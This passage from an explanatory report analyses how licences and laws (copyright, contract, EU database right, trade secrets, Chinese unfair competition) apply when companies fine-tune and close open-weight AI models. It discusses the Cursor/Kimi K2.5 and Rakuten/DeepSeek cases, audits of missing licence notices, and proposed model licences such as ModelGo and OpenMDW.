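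If the company clicked "accept", the agreement may bind it whether or not copyright covers the weights. But in the United States, federal copyright law can override a contract claim that is equivalent to a copyright claim, and courts disagree about when it does. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use that came with a database, reasoning that a contract affects only the people who made it. In 2022, however, another appeals court held that copyright law overrode a claim by Genius, a website whose users transcribe song lyrics. Genius didn't own the lyrics, but it complained that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms.

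In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup went further. Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from the social network X. Alsup held that X was using standard terms, imposed on the public at large, to build a private copyright system that conflicted with actual copyright law. He distinguished these terms from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties.

Under these rulings, a term requiring the company to share its fine-tuned weights would be at some risk of being unenforceable, because it controls how people copy and adapt a work, just as copyright does. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the least likely to be enforced, and narrow rules against harmful uses to be more likely. A ban on commercial use falls somewhere in between, since courts have been more willing to enforce promises to pay.

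A contract doesn't bind someone who got the weights from a third party. This matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the licence allows people to pass the file on. Henderson and Lemley observe that people regularly upload models again with the terms changed or missing. A company that downloads such a copy hasn't agreed to the original terms. The laboratory could require each downloader to get the next person's agreement, but if somebody failed to do so, it could sue only that person, who might be a student with no money.

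In 2023 Meta sent takedown requests, which rely on copyright, to unofficial repositories hosting the weights of its first Llama model, but it eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and people contested the requests. By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. They suggest that large AI companies have reason to hesitate, because these companies collect other people's data, sometimes in breach of a website's terms. A company that persuaded a court to enforce such terms strictly could soon find the ruling used against it.

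### Database rights and trade secrets

A 1996 European Union directive gives the maker of a database a separate right if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. Like copyright, this right applies to people who have no contract with its owner, so the laboratory could enforce it against a company that got the weights from a third party. The right also seems close enough to copyright to be covered by GPL-3.0's phrase about copyright-like laws, which would make the licence enforceable in Europe.

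The EU's database right doesn't fit weights well. The directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2004, in a dispute over lists of horse races, that money spent on creating data doesn't count as money spent on obtaining it. Training creates the weights, so its cost probably doesn't help a laboratory qualify for the right. The right is more likely to cover a training dataset that the laboratory gathered and checked, but a company that copies only the weights hasn't copied that dataset. The United States has no equivalent right.

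Trade-secret law doesn't help the laboratory either, because publishing the file ended its secrecy. Henderson and Lemley explain that a claim over material shared with the world would need an enforceable contract requiring people to keep it secret. An open licence lets people share the file, so neither the first downloader nor anyone after them has to keep it secret.

The company, however, can use trade-secret law to protect its own version, because its fine-tuned weights have never left its servers and the support records were never public. If an employee took the fine-tuned weights to a competitor, the company would have a good claim even if nobody can own copyright in weights.

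### A Chinese ruling on model parameters

A Beijing court has used unfair-competition law to protect a developer's interest in its model parameters. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, introduced an effect in June 2020 that turned live video of users into comic-style characters. Its developers had trained the model behind it on characters drawn by artists and matching photographs of real people. Seven weeks later, Yiruike added a very similar effect to its app, B612. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan.

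On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a lower court's decision for Douyin. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that Douyin's and Yiruike's models were largely identical in their design and in the data of their convolutional layers, the parts of a network that detect patterns in images. Yiruike did not adequately prove that the differences were substantial. The court found that Yiruike had used Douyin's design and parameters without permission, contrary to the business ethics of the field. It protected Douyin's model under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not under copyright law. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes the judgment as China's first to protect a model's structure and parameters in this way.

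China's Supreme People's Court included the case in a list of typical cases that September, which gives the ruling influence beyond Beijing. Chinese courts don't follow precedent as English or American courts do, but National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) explains that such lists are meant to make court decisions more consistent.

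This ground could apply to someone who got the weights from a third party, because it depends on how a competitor behaved, not on whether it signed anything. In the Douyin case, the court looked at whether Yiruike probably had access to the model, how closely the two models matched, and whether Yiruike could show that it had developed its own. A laboratory could bring similar evidence against a company that removed the licence from a copied model.

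But Douyin ran its model inside its own app, and nothing suggests that it invited anyone to copy it. A laboratory that publishes weights under the MIT licence has invited people to copy them, so a Chinese court would have little reason to call the company's conduct unfair. The argument is better for a GPL model, since the company would have benefited from the release without meeting the licence's conditions. Even then, the laboratory would need to show competitive harm. The court stressed the money and users that Douyin gained from its effect, and a laboratory that gives its model away may have no such money or users to lose, unless it also sells access, as DeepSeek does. If the laboratory won, the court could order the company to stop and pay damages, but it seems much less likely to order the company to publish the fine-tuned weights.

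American law probably offers nothing similar. Henderson and Lemley explain that copyright law overrides unfair-competition claims based on copying, even when copyright doesn't protect the thing copied. Congress left some things unprotected so that people could use them, and a state-law claim would undo that choice.

### The consequences for each kind of licence

Suppose the company fine-tunes a released model and supplies the result as a closed product. The table shows the obligations it would have if copyright covers weights, and those that would remain if neither copyright nor a similar right does.

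| Licence and product | If copyright covers weights | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, shipped in an app | Include the notices | Nothing |
| GPL-3.0, hosted | Nothing to customers | Nothing |
| GPL-3.0, shipped in an app | Supply source and let customers pass the model on | Nothing for the weights; source for any GPL code in the app |
| AGPL-3.0, hosted | Offer source to users | Nothing for the weights; source for any AGPL code the company modified |
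| Llama 3.1 licence, shipped in an app | Pass on the licence, show the "Built with" notice and follow the naming rule | The same, if the company agreed to the terms and courts enforce them |

The company gains most from weak copyright when the licence has the strictest conditions. Under the MIT licence, it would only avoid including a short licence file. Under the GPL, it could sell the hospitals a closed copy without having to let each hospital pass the model to a competitor. Under the AGPL, it could keep the fine-tuned weights private while selling access to them. The laboratory thus loses the most protection when it has chosen a copyleft licence to keep its model open. Meta could keep some control through its click-through agreement, although that agreement doesn't require anyone to share improvements.

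The company would struggle to protect its own product for the same reason. If copyright doesn't cover the laboratory's weights, it probably doesn't cover the fine-tuned ones either. A competitor could take them out of the company's app and sell them, unless it had agreed not to. Technical locks might not help much, because the American law against breaking them protects access only to copyrighted works. The company could lock its own program code, which copyright does cover, but it would have to argue that this protected the weights as well. Keeping the weights on its own servers would be safer, because secrecy would protect them.

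Hosting is also safer for a company that isn't sure courts would accept the argument that copyright doesn't cover weights. Selling access to a model under plain GPL-3.0 is lawful either way. A company that ships a closed copy needs the argument to succeed in every country where it has customers, including Britain. A company that hosts a fine-tuned AGPL model without offering the source takes a similar risk, and no court appears to have decided the question.

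## Closed products built on permissively licensed models

The MIT licence and Apache-2.0 do not require anyone to share an improved version of a model, so a company that closes a model released under either licence can ignore most of the arguments about source code and derivatives. At most, it must include a few lines of text with the copies it distributes. Many publishers and companies omit even those lines, and some laboratories add their own condition to a licence that people still call MIT.

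### What the two licences require

The MIT licence's only condition is that "all copies or substantial portions" of the software include the copyright notice, usually a line with a year and a name, and the permission notice, which is the text of the licence itself. This applies whether or not a company has changed the model or charges for it. The company may put the notices wherever it likes, for instance in a file beside the weights or on a screen that lists open-source components.

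Section 4 of Apache-2.0 sets more conditions on redistribution. Anyone who passes on the work or a derivative of it must give recipients a copy of the licence. They must put a prominent notice of the change in any file they changed, and keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices in any source form they distribute. If the original release includes a NOTICE text file, they must also reproduce its credits in a file of their own, in the documentation or on a screen where credits normally appear.

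The same section lets the company apply "additional or different license terms" to its own changes, or to the derivative as a whole, if it meets these conditions. A company can therefore sell a fine-tuned Apache model under a contract that forbids customers to copy it. The MIT licence also allows this, because it lets people sublicense the software and sell copies.

Hosting a model triggers almost none of the duties in permissive licences, because customers receive no copy. Read literally, the MIT licence's notice condition also covers the copies on the company's own servers, but the company meets it by keeping the licence file. Under Apache-2.0, a company that sues anyone on the ground that the model infringes a patent loses the patent licence that came with the model, even if it only hosts the model.

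If the company with the support records ships its fine-tuned model inside a desktop program, it has more to do:

| Task | MIT | Apache-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Include the licence text | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the laboratory's copyright notice | Yes | Yes, in the source form |
| Reproduce the credits in a NOTICE file | No | Yes, if the release has one |
| State that it changed the files | No | Yes |
| Supply the training code or support records | No | No |
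| Let customers pass the fine-tuned model on | No | No |

Apache-2.0 defines source form much as the GPL does, as the preferred form for making modifications, so the argument about whether weights are source code could in theory affect the second row. A sensible company will keep the notice anyway, because doing so is easy. The notice records the laboratory's permission for its own model, which customers can download for themselves, and gives them no right to the company's changes.

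Leaving out text that a licence requires can be copyright infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US federal appeals court considered a free licence for model-railway software that required people to keep the author credits and describe their changes. The court held that these requirements were conditions of the copyright permission, so ignoring them could infringe copyright, not just breach a contract. A laboratory would still need a copyright in its model's weights to rely on this ruling.

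The company can keep only the notices it received. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues point out that Google's language model bert-base-uncased, released under Apache-2.0, comes with the licence text but names no copyright holder. Another model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 907 applications in their sample use, lacks the full licence text. They argue that reuse of such models may not be covered by the licence, in which case ordinary copyright applies and only the author may copy the work. This seems too pessimistic when the laboratory itself left the text out, since a court is unlikely to let it label a model Apache-2.0 and then sue people for omitting a notice it never wrote. The risk is greater when a third party removed the laboratory's notice before uploading the model again, because the laboratory did nothing to suggest that people could omit it.

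### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

On 19 March 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, released a programming model called Composer 2. Cursor had built it by further training Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released with open weights in January. Customers use Composer 2 through the editor and do not receive its weights. Cursor charged $0.50 for each million tokens (word fragments) that customers sent to the model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the launch post attributed the model's gains to Cursor's first run of "continued pretraining" but did not name the model it had started from.

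Accounts differ on who discovered that Cursor had built its new coding model on Kimi. eWeek reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees, who examined the model themselves. Synopticon Research (2026) credits a developer who found the base within 24 hours. All three could be true if a user noticed a trace and Moonshot's staff then checked it. Cursor confirmed the finding, and its co-founder Aman Sanger said that not mentioning Kimi in the launch post was "a miss". Lee Robinson, also of Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base.

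Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published later that month, identifies the base model as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor chose it after comparing several candidates, then trained it further on a large collection of mostly code. The company then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many programming tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. This stage updated all the model's weights.

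On a benchmark that Cursor built from its own engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The difference was much smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs in several programming languages, where Composer 2 scored 73.7 and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's set-up and 73.0 in Moonshot's. Cursor clearly improved the model for its own customers, but it started with a very capable model that it had not paid to train.

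Under the plain MIT licence, Cursor would have had no obligations to its customers, not even to name the base model, but Kimi K2.5 came with an extra clause. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for the earlier Kimi K2, reproduces the MIT text and adds a condition for commercial products or services that use the model or a derivative of it. If such a product has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, it must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2" on its user interface. A commenter called Tepix, in the discussion thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, quotes the same paragraph from the K2.5 licence, with "Kimi K2.5" in place of "Kimi K2". The European Open Source AI Index also lists K2.5 under a modified MIT licence.

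Moonshot's clause applies to commercial use whether or not the company distributes copies, so it covers hosted products that the ordinary MIT condition does not. A company that displays the name can still close the model by keeping its weights, code and data private.

Cursor was far below the user threshold. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that it has more than one million daily users and around 50,000 business customers. Synopticon Research puts Cursor's annualised revenue above $2 billion, or roughly $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the revenue threshold. That site isn't an especially strong source, but Cursor would exceed the threshold even if the estimate were several times too high. Cursor might argue that only revenue from Composer 2 should count, since its editor also offers other companies' models. This argument looks weak, because the clause refers to the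 product that the model is used for, and customers pay for the editor.

Moonshot's employees at first seemed to think that Cursor had done something wrong. DeepakNess writes in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5* that several of them posted that Cursor had not approached Moonshot about licensing, and that the posts then disappeared. Other critics wrongly claimed that Moonshot's terms ruled out all commercial use, when the licence allows anyone to sell the model.

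On 20 March, Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as "an authorized commercial partnership". Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, reproduced the statement in full and dated it to the day after the launch (Willison, 2026). Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other firms. According to The Decoder, the commercial licence also ran through Fireworks.

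Cursor probably didn't meet the public licence's requirement to display the base model's name prominently. The press reports describe its launch materials and not every screen of the editor, but users would hardly have needed to search for the name if the editor had displayed it prominently. Whether Cursor had to display it depends on a contract that neither company has published. Moonshot could have excused Fireworks' customers from the requirement, because a copyright holder can offer the same work to different people on different terms.

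The date of that contract also matters, but Moonshot's statement doesn't give it or mention the display requirement. The deleted posts might mean that some of Moonshot's staff didn't know about an existing deal with Fireworks, or that Moonshot agreed to one only after the launch. Sanger apologised for a blog post but didn't admit a breach of the licence. This evidence supports the claim that Cursor hid something its customers might have wanted to know, but not that it broke Moonshot's terms. Moonshot is the only party that could sue over the clause, and it has publicly called the arrangement authorised.

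Cursor also passed some copies to Fireworks. According to Cursor's technical report, Cursor uploaded the changes to the weights at each step of the reinforcement learning, and Fireworks downloaded them and rebuilt the new model on its own machines. Under the MIT condition, the notices should have gone with that copy, but Fireworks already had Kimi K2.5, so it would have lost nothing if the licence file was missing.

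Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026. Handy AI (2026) reported in *Model Drop* that day that Cursor had built it on the same version of Kimi K2.5 and spent 85% of the total computing on its own training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also names Kimi K2.5 as the base. This time the origin was public from the start, as Sanger had promised. Willison noted that Moonshot put stricter terms on large hosting businesses when it released Kimi K3 in July.

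### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek V3

Two days before Composer 2 appeared, the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, a language model of about 700 billion parameters. Rakuten published the weights for anyone to download, so the model wasn't closed. Because this gave copies to the public, the MIT licence's notice condition would have applied in full if Rakuten had started from someone else's MIT-licensed model.

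Rakuten (2026) presented the model as Japan's largest high-performance AI model and released it under Apache-2.0. The government-backed GENIAC programme paid part of the training cost. In the announcement, Rakuten credited "the best from the open source community" together with its own bilingual data, engineering and research. It named no base model there or in the model card, which lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time.

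DeepSeek V3 has the same two figures. The news site Coinlive reported that people who inspected Rakuten's files found the name "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file, which tells the software how to assemble the network. The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC also describes the settings as almost identical and considers Rakuten's model a repackaged V3. A matching configuration is strong circumstantial evidence but not proof, because another developer could copy a network's design and train it from scratch. Anyone with enough storage could test this by comparing the two models' weights, which are both public. A fine-tuned copy would resemble the original far more closely than an independently trained model would.

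The claim about the licence has weaker support. KOCPC reports that Rakuten replaced DeepSeek's MIT licence file with an Apache-2.0 one and added a NOTICE file, and that critics accused the company of laundering the licence. Rakuten doesn't address the accusation in its announcement or model card. The removal of the MIT file remains an allegation without a reply from Rakuten or a stronger report of what was in the repository on the first day.

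KOCPC also assumes that DeepSeek V3 was under the MIT licence, but the licence depends on the version. A post in *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, notes that DeepSeek had put only V3's code under the MIT licence and the model under a licence of its own. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reports that the improved V3 of March 2025 was released under the MIT licence instead. If Rakuten began with the first version, it had to meet different conditions, and an MIT notice would not have been enough.

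If KOCPC's account is right and Rakuten used a later version, the company breached the MIT licence for as long as the notice was missing. The MIT licence allows sublicensing, so Rakuten could release the model under Apache-2.0 if it kept DeepSeek's copyright line and the MIT text somewhere in the release. A NOTICE file containing both would have corrected the breach for later downloads, and Apache-2.0 would then have required anyone redistributing the model to keep those credits. Unlike GPL-3.0, the MIT licence has no rule that restores a violator's rights after a correction, so earlier copies would remain unlicensed in principle, though DeepSeek would gain very little by suing over them.

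Comparing Rakuten with Cursor shows a weakness in the licences. Rakuten gave its model away, so it had to credit DeepSeek if it had used an MIT version. If it had kept the model on its own servers and sold subscriptions, the MIT licence would not have required any public credit.

### Counting the missing terms and notices

Jewitt and colleagues ran two audits, with different designs, to measure how often licence terms get lost. For the first, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), they collected the records of 1.6 million models and 364,917 datasets. They then searched GitHub for Python programs that name any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". To exclude programs that only mention a model in a comment, they analysed the structure of the code and looked for about 11,000 known patterns for loading a model. This left 136,375 projects that use 6,999 different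 models.

The researchers then sorted the licences into categories, such as permissive, copyleft, non-commercial and model-specific, and used a table of rules to decide whether each project's licence was compatible with the model's. They counted 128,568 of the 362,424 links between a model and a project (35.5%) as violations. Permissively licensed projects that used models with model-specific licences made up 84.9% of the violations. Those that used non-commercial models made up another 7.0%, and those that used copyleft models only 1.3%, partly because copyleft models are rare.

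Much of the 35.5% comes from one rule. Many model licences require anyone who distributes a product containing the model to pass on the original terms, and the researchers treated this as a duty for applications. When they checked the same links against two compatibility tables made mainly for ordinary software, the rates were 1.1% and 3.2%. The researchers reasonably object that those tables don't cover the terms of model licences. But their own rate would fall to about 5% without the projects that combine a model licence with a permissive one, so the result depends heavily on whether the duty applied to each of those projects.

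It may not have applied to many of the projects because, like the StarCoder applications, they may load a model by name and have the user's computer download the weights from the publisher. A developer who puts the MIT licence on such a program licenses only the program. The comparison also counts each link between a project and a model, so a project that uses several models can count several times. The 35.5% figure therefore measures how often a project's licence fails to reflect the model's terms, and the share of actual breaches is probably much lower.

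The first audit also didn't measure whether people keep MIT and Apache notices, because it counted a permissive model in a permissive project as compatible even if the developer had deleted every credit. The second audit looked for the text of the notices. Jewitt and colleagues started from 1.9 million models listed on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those they could connect to both a named training dataset and an application on GitHub. This left 124,278 chains, made up of 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. In 28,724 of the chains, the dataset, model and application all had permissive licence labels (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause).

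The researchers searched the files in these chains for at least 90% of the licence's wording and a copyright notice that identified someone. Only 132 of 4,077 models (3.2%) had both, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 well-known organisations, only seven had both, and 12 of the organisations had not included the licence text with any of theirs.

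The two sites probably differ because software developers on GitHub expect a file called LICENSE at the top of a project, while Hugging Face asks publishers to enter the licence as a label on the model card. Most publishers seem to think the label is enough. A laboratory that releases its own model with only the label isn't breaching anything, because it can't infringe its own copyright. But the audit's 4,077 models include fine-tunes and other copies of earlier models as well as originals, and the researchers do not report them separately. For a fine-tune of someone else's MIT model, a missing notice is a breach if the original had one.

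The researchers checked whether notices survive in applications that use the few models with both items. Across 2,104 links between models and applications, they found the model's copyright notice in 121 of the applications, which is the 5.75% already mentioned. Dataset notices survived more often, with 16 of 58 appearing in models trained on the datasets, but that sample is tiny and a model may not contain a copy of its training data.

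The method is sound for what it measures. The researchers compared their search with a full scan of 1,089 repositories and found that it missed the licence information completely in 6.4% of them, mostly applications. That is far too few to explain the result for models. They searched for an exact match of the notice, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation, so they would have missed a reworded credit, but the MIT licence requires the notice itself.

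It is less clear whether the other 1,983 applications broke a licence. The researchers compare a model to a software dependency, a component that a program needs to run, but a program that leaves users to download a dependency doesn't usually have to carry its licence. The audit would need to separate such programs from those that bundle the weights to establish how many developers are in breach. The researchers say that they aren't lawyers and don't decide individual cases.

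Counting labels can also miss conflicts that arise from training data. Duan and colleagues' 2025 paper on the licensing "quagmire", from the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the example of SmolLM, which learned from text generated by Llama 3.1. An audit that follows only the listed base model and the weights would find no conflict. Even if Meta's naming rule binds SmolLM's developers, nothing in the weights or the licence file would reveal that. An auditor would have to read how the developers made the training data, and then decide a legal question that Duan and colleagues leave open.

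If a public repository contains a copy of someone else's MIT-licensed model without the MIT notice, anyone can see the breach, assuming that copyright covers the weights. A saved copy of Rakuten's repository from the day of release would therefore easily settle the accusation against the company.

Hosted products leave no such evidence. Both audits found their applications on public GitHub pages, where Composer 2 would never have appeared. This hardly matters for a model under the plain MIT licence or Apache-2.0, because the host has almost no duties to breach, but it matters a great deal for a clause like Moonshot's. To check compliance with such a clause, an outsider must know which model the company uses, how much money the product makes and whether a private agreement overrides the public terms. Usually only the company and its partners know all three.

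Closed products that include the weights, such as phone apps and desktop programs, must also include the licence notices. An auditor could unpack an app, look for the licence text and compare the weights with well-known open models. Neither of Jewitt and colleagues' audits did this. Notices might be missing less often here than on Hugging Face, because software companies often have staff who check the licences of the components they ship. But nearly all of the 462 models and datasets from well-known organisations lacked the licence text, even though they came from companies with large legal departments.

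## Clauses written to prevent closing

The MIT licence, Apache-2.0 and plain GPL-3.0 let a company host a fine-tuned model and keep it private. AGPL-3.0 requires a host to offer source only if it modified the model. In response, lawyers and researchers have written terms for models, though not all of these are meant to prevent closing.

How far each proposal goes depends on whether it covers companies that host a model, whether that includes companies that haven't changed the model, and whether it covers the model's outputs. It also depends on what companies must disclose and whether the proposal loses its force if copyright doesn't cover weights.

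### ModelGo's copyleft licence

Duan and colleagues drafted the ModelGo licences because they think software licences don't let publishers control hosting and distillation. Much as with Creative Commons, a publisher picks from five options: attribution, non-commercial use, no derivatives, responsible use and open source. Duan submitted MG-BY-OS, which combines attribution with open source, to the Open Source Initiative for approval in February 2025 (Duan, 2025, *ModelGo Attribution-OpenSource License, Version 2.0*).

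In MG-BY-OS, "Distribution" triggers the duties, as conveying does in the GPL, but the definition includes providing the licensed materials as a hosted service. Someone who hosts an exact copy therefore has the same duties as someone who ships one. Both must give each recipient the licence, keep the authors' notices, and provide the model in "Source Code Form". They must also date and mark any modification and put derivatives under the same licence. A model distilled from the original's outputs counts as a derivative.

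The company with the support records would look for a loophole in the definition of hosting. The definition mentions only "Licensed Materials", the laboratory's own release, and not "Derivative Materials", which include fine-tuned models. The company could argue that hosted fine-tunes were therefore left out. The laboratory has a decent answer, because the definition also covers other ways of sharing derivatives and gives hosting only as an example. Still, hosted fine-tunes are the case that matters most, since a hosted original contains nothing that the public can't already download. Adding "or Derivative Materials" would settle the question, but Duan's later versions have the same omission.

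The licence defines "Source Code Form" as the preferred form for modifying *and reproducing* the model. Reproducing a fine-tuned model might require the support records, and the licence excludes training data from the laboratory's materials but has no matching exclusion for derivatives. A court probably wouldn't make the company hand over its records because of the single word "reproducing". *Pre-Advice for ModelGo Licenses Review* (Duan, 2025) also describes the licence as requiring open weights, code and scripts, but not data.

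Under the February text, anyone who distributes outputs only has to say that the outputs may contain AI-generated content. Duan's March 2025 resubmission replaced this with a notice on datasets made from outputs. Neither version puts the generated text under copyleft, so a company can sell reports generated by its model and keep the model closed.

Duan's revision probably weakened the licence if copyright doesn't cover weights. The February text bound anyone who used the model, in the wording of a contract. The March text binds anyone "exercising the rights granted", and the company could argue that the laboratory had no rights to grant.

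Duan later renamed the licence MG-BY-SA, for "share-alike". His April 2026 version, posted in *Output derivatives clause* (Duan, 2026), deals with distillation separately. It defines "Extracted Models" as models trained on outputs to behave like the original. These must stay under the same licence and carry a notice of their origin. The new version also replaces "Source Code Form" with a form preferred for modifying, operating and adapting the model. This change drops the word "reproducing" and makes it fairly clear that weights are enough.

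### Licences that restrict what people do with a model

OpenRAIL-M is a family of "responsible AI" licences that Contractor and colleagues adapted from Apache-2.0 in 2022. The code model StarCoder has a licence from this family. DeepSeek (2023) followed the same pattern in its *DeepSeek License Agreement*, which covered the first version of its V3 model.

DeepSeek's licence lets people host the model or its derivatives for others, modified or not, mainly on the condition that their agreements with users include the licence's list of forbidden uses as an enforceable term. The list includes military use, spreading falsehoods to harm people, and fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. If the company built its support service on such a model, it would have to forbid an insurer from using the service to reject claims with no human involved.

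The hosting condition in DeepSeek's licence names derivatives, so it covers hosted fine-tunes more clearly than ModelGo's wording does. The licence also counts distilled models as derivatives, so its use restrictions apply to them too. It claims no rights in the text a model generates, but it bars people from using that text for a forbidden purpose.

The company can still close the model. It may license its modified version on its own terms, as long as they forbid the same uses, and it doesn't have to give anyone weights, code or data. It must include the licence and the notices with any copy it distributes. The agreement is written as a contract under Chinese law, so parts of it might still be enforceable, at least against people who accepted it, if a court ruled that copyright doesn't cover weights.

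These terms are easily lost, and nearly all the StarCoder applications had dropped them. DeepSeek also reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it has no obvious way to control a downloaded copy running on someone else's server.

### Copyleft that starts from the training data

Shanklin, Hine, Novelli and colleagues propose the Contextual Copyleft AI License (CCAI) in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology*. Programmers would attach the licence to their code, and a developer who trained a generative model on that code would have to disclose the model's architecture and training data.

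The proposal depends on treating a model as a derivative work of the code it was trained on. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хватит халявы* ("Enough freebies"), on the Russian site SecurityLab, that the researchers consider the licence workable under current law, with one large reservation. If American courts decide that training is fair use, a developer doesn't need the programmer's permission and can ignore the licence's conditions.

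CCAI avoids the weakness of relying on copyright in weights, because it relies on the programmer's copyright in the code, which is secure. But it works only if courts hold that training requires permission and that the model is a derivative of the code. The Munich ruling on song lyrics supports the second point only where a model has memorised the work.

CCAI is as much a burden as a tool for the laboratory. If the laboratory's training data included CCAI code, it would have to publish all of that data before it could complain about anyone else. The company would presumably inherit this duty by fine-tuning the laboratory's model, even though the company's support records contain no code.

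Such terms would matter a great deal if programmers adopted them widely. inno3's *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses* cites a study by Katzy and colleagues, which found that about 16 million of 171 million comments at the top of files in training datasets declared a strong copyleft licence. But those programmers chose ordinary copyleft licences, and a new licence can't apply to code that developers have already copied under the old one.

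### A note on how to read an existing licence

The French consultancy inno3 proposes an AI Model Component Note, a statement that copyright holders attach to a program under an existing copyleft licence to explain how they read that licence when the program contains a model. The current version, 1.1, is a draft from June 2026.

According to the Note, a model that determines how the program behaves is part of the program, whatever file it comes in. Its source is whatever a skilled person needs to retrain, fine-tune or replace it: the weights, the architecture, the training code and settings, and instructions for putting a changed model back into the program. The distributor must also supply the training data, say where others can get it, or describe it well enough for someone to assemble an equivalent set.

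The Note would have helped Stockfish's developers in their dispute with ChessBase, which sold a proprietary network together with GPL code. The Note doesn't add duties to the underlying licence, and the licence prevails if the two conflict. It therefore doesn't cover hosting when attached to the GPL, and when attached to the AGPL it covers a hosted program only if the host modified the program. The company could also avoid the Note by moving the model out of its app and having the app call it on a server, because the Note doesn't cover models that a program reaches through a public interface.

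inno3 defends the approach with two precedents. The Linux kernel's developers published a note saying that ordinary programs running on the kernel aren't derivative works, and Larry Wall published a similar one about scripts for his Perl language. The industry has relied on both for decades without a court ever ruling on them. But those notes told users that they owed *less* than they might have feared, and a judge will readily hold a copyright holder to a promise like that. inno3's Note tells users that they owe more. GPL-3.0 lets recipients remove added terms that amount to further restrictions, so the company's lawyers would call the Note one of those.

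inno3 argues that a published reading still makes it costlier for a distributor to claim the opposite. That seems right, especially where the licence is ambiguous, and the meaning of source code for a model is about as ambiguous as a licence term gets.

The Note also works fairly well despite doubts about whether copyright covers weights, but only for a model that comes with copyrighted code. A company that distributes the laboratory's GPL program needs permission for the code, and the laboratory can grant it on condition that the company releases the source of the whole program. A company that takes only the weights and runs them with other software doesn't need that permission.

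### copyleft-next

inno3 calls its Note simpler than waiting for copyleft-next, a new copyleft licence that Bradley Kuhn and Richard Fontana began working on again in July 2025. Since the licence is unfinished, nobody can say whether it will cover hosted models or how it will define a model's source, a question that Kuhn thinks will take at least a decade to answer well.

### OpenMDW

The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW sets out what people may do with a released model but doesn't prevent anyone from closing it. Dolan (2026) submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative in August, explaining in *For Approval* that academic researchers had struggled to work out which licence to put on which part of a release. OpenMDW covers the architecture, weights, data, code and documentation together. It gives permission under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights, so users needn't know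 which of these protects the weights.

OpenMDW requires anyone who distributes the materials to keep the licence text and any applicable notices. It doesn't mention hosting, and it explicitly puts no restrictions on outputs. If the laboratory had used OpenMDW, the company could sell its fine-tuned model in any form and keep everything else private. A finding that weights lack copyright would change almost nothing, because the licence has so few conditions to enforce.

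Publishers are adopting the OpenMDW licence. OpenMDW (2026) counted 48 groups of models from 12 publishers by the end of August, and Dolan's list includes 19 models from NVIDIA. As more publishers choose this licence, there are fewer models that anyone has a duty to share.

Under OpenMDW, anyone who sues over a claim that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses all rights under the licence, unless they are responding to a similar suit. Richard Fontana, replying to Dolan, gave the example of an open-source developer who finds that a model reproduces their code. If the developer sued, they would lose the right to use the model and any code that came with it. Similarly, if the laboratory had trained on the company's help pages without permission, the company could not sue over them without losing its rights to the model its product depends on. Dolan replied that the Initiative had once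 approved a licence with a comparable provision.

### The answers side by side

| Proposal | Covers hosting? | Covers unmodified hosting? | Covers outputs? | What a company must disclose | If copyright doesn't cover weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelGo MG-BY-OS, later MG-BY-SA | Yes, though the wording leaves doubt about fine-tunes | Yes | Not the text itself; models distilled from it, yes | Weights and any code it distributes, but probably not data | Survives only as a contract |
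| OpenRAIL-M and DeepSeek's 2023 licence | Yes | Yes | Forbidden uses apply to the text and to distilled models | Licence, notices and forbidden uses | Survives only as a contract |
| Contextual Copyleft | Aimed at closed models, which are mostly hosted | Aimed at whoever trains the model | Aimed at the model, not its text | Architecture and training data | Unaffected, but fails if training needs no permission |
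| AI Model Component Note | Only if the underlying licence does | No, even with the AGPL | No | Weights, training code, and the data or a description of it | Works only for a model that comes with copyrighted code |
| copyleft-next | Unfinished | Unfinished | Unfinished | Unfinished | Unfinished |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | No | No | No | Licence and notices, if it distributes copies | Hardly matters |

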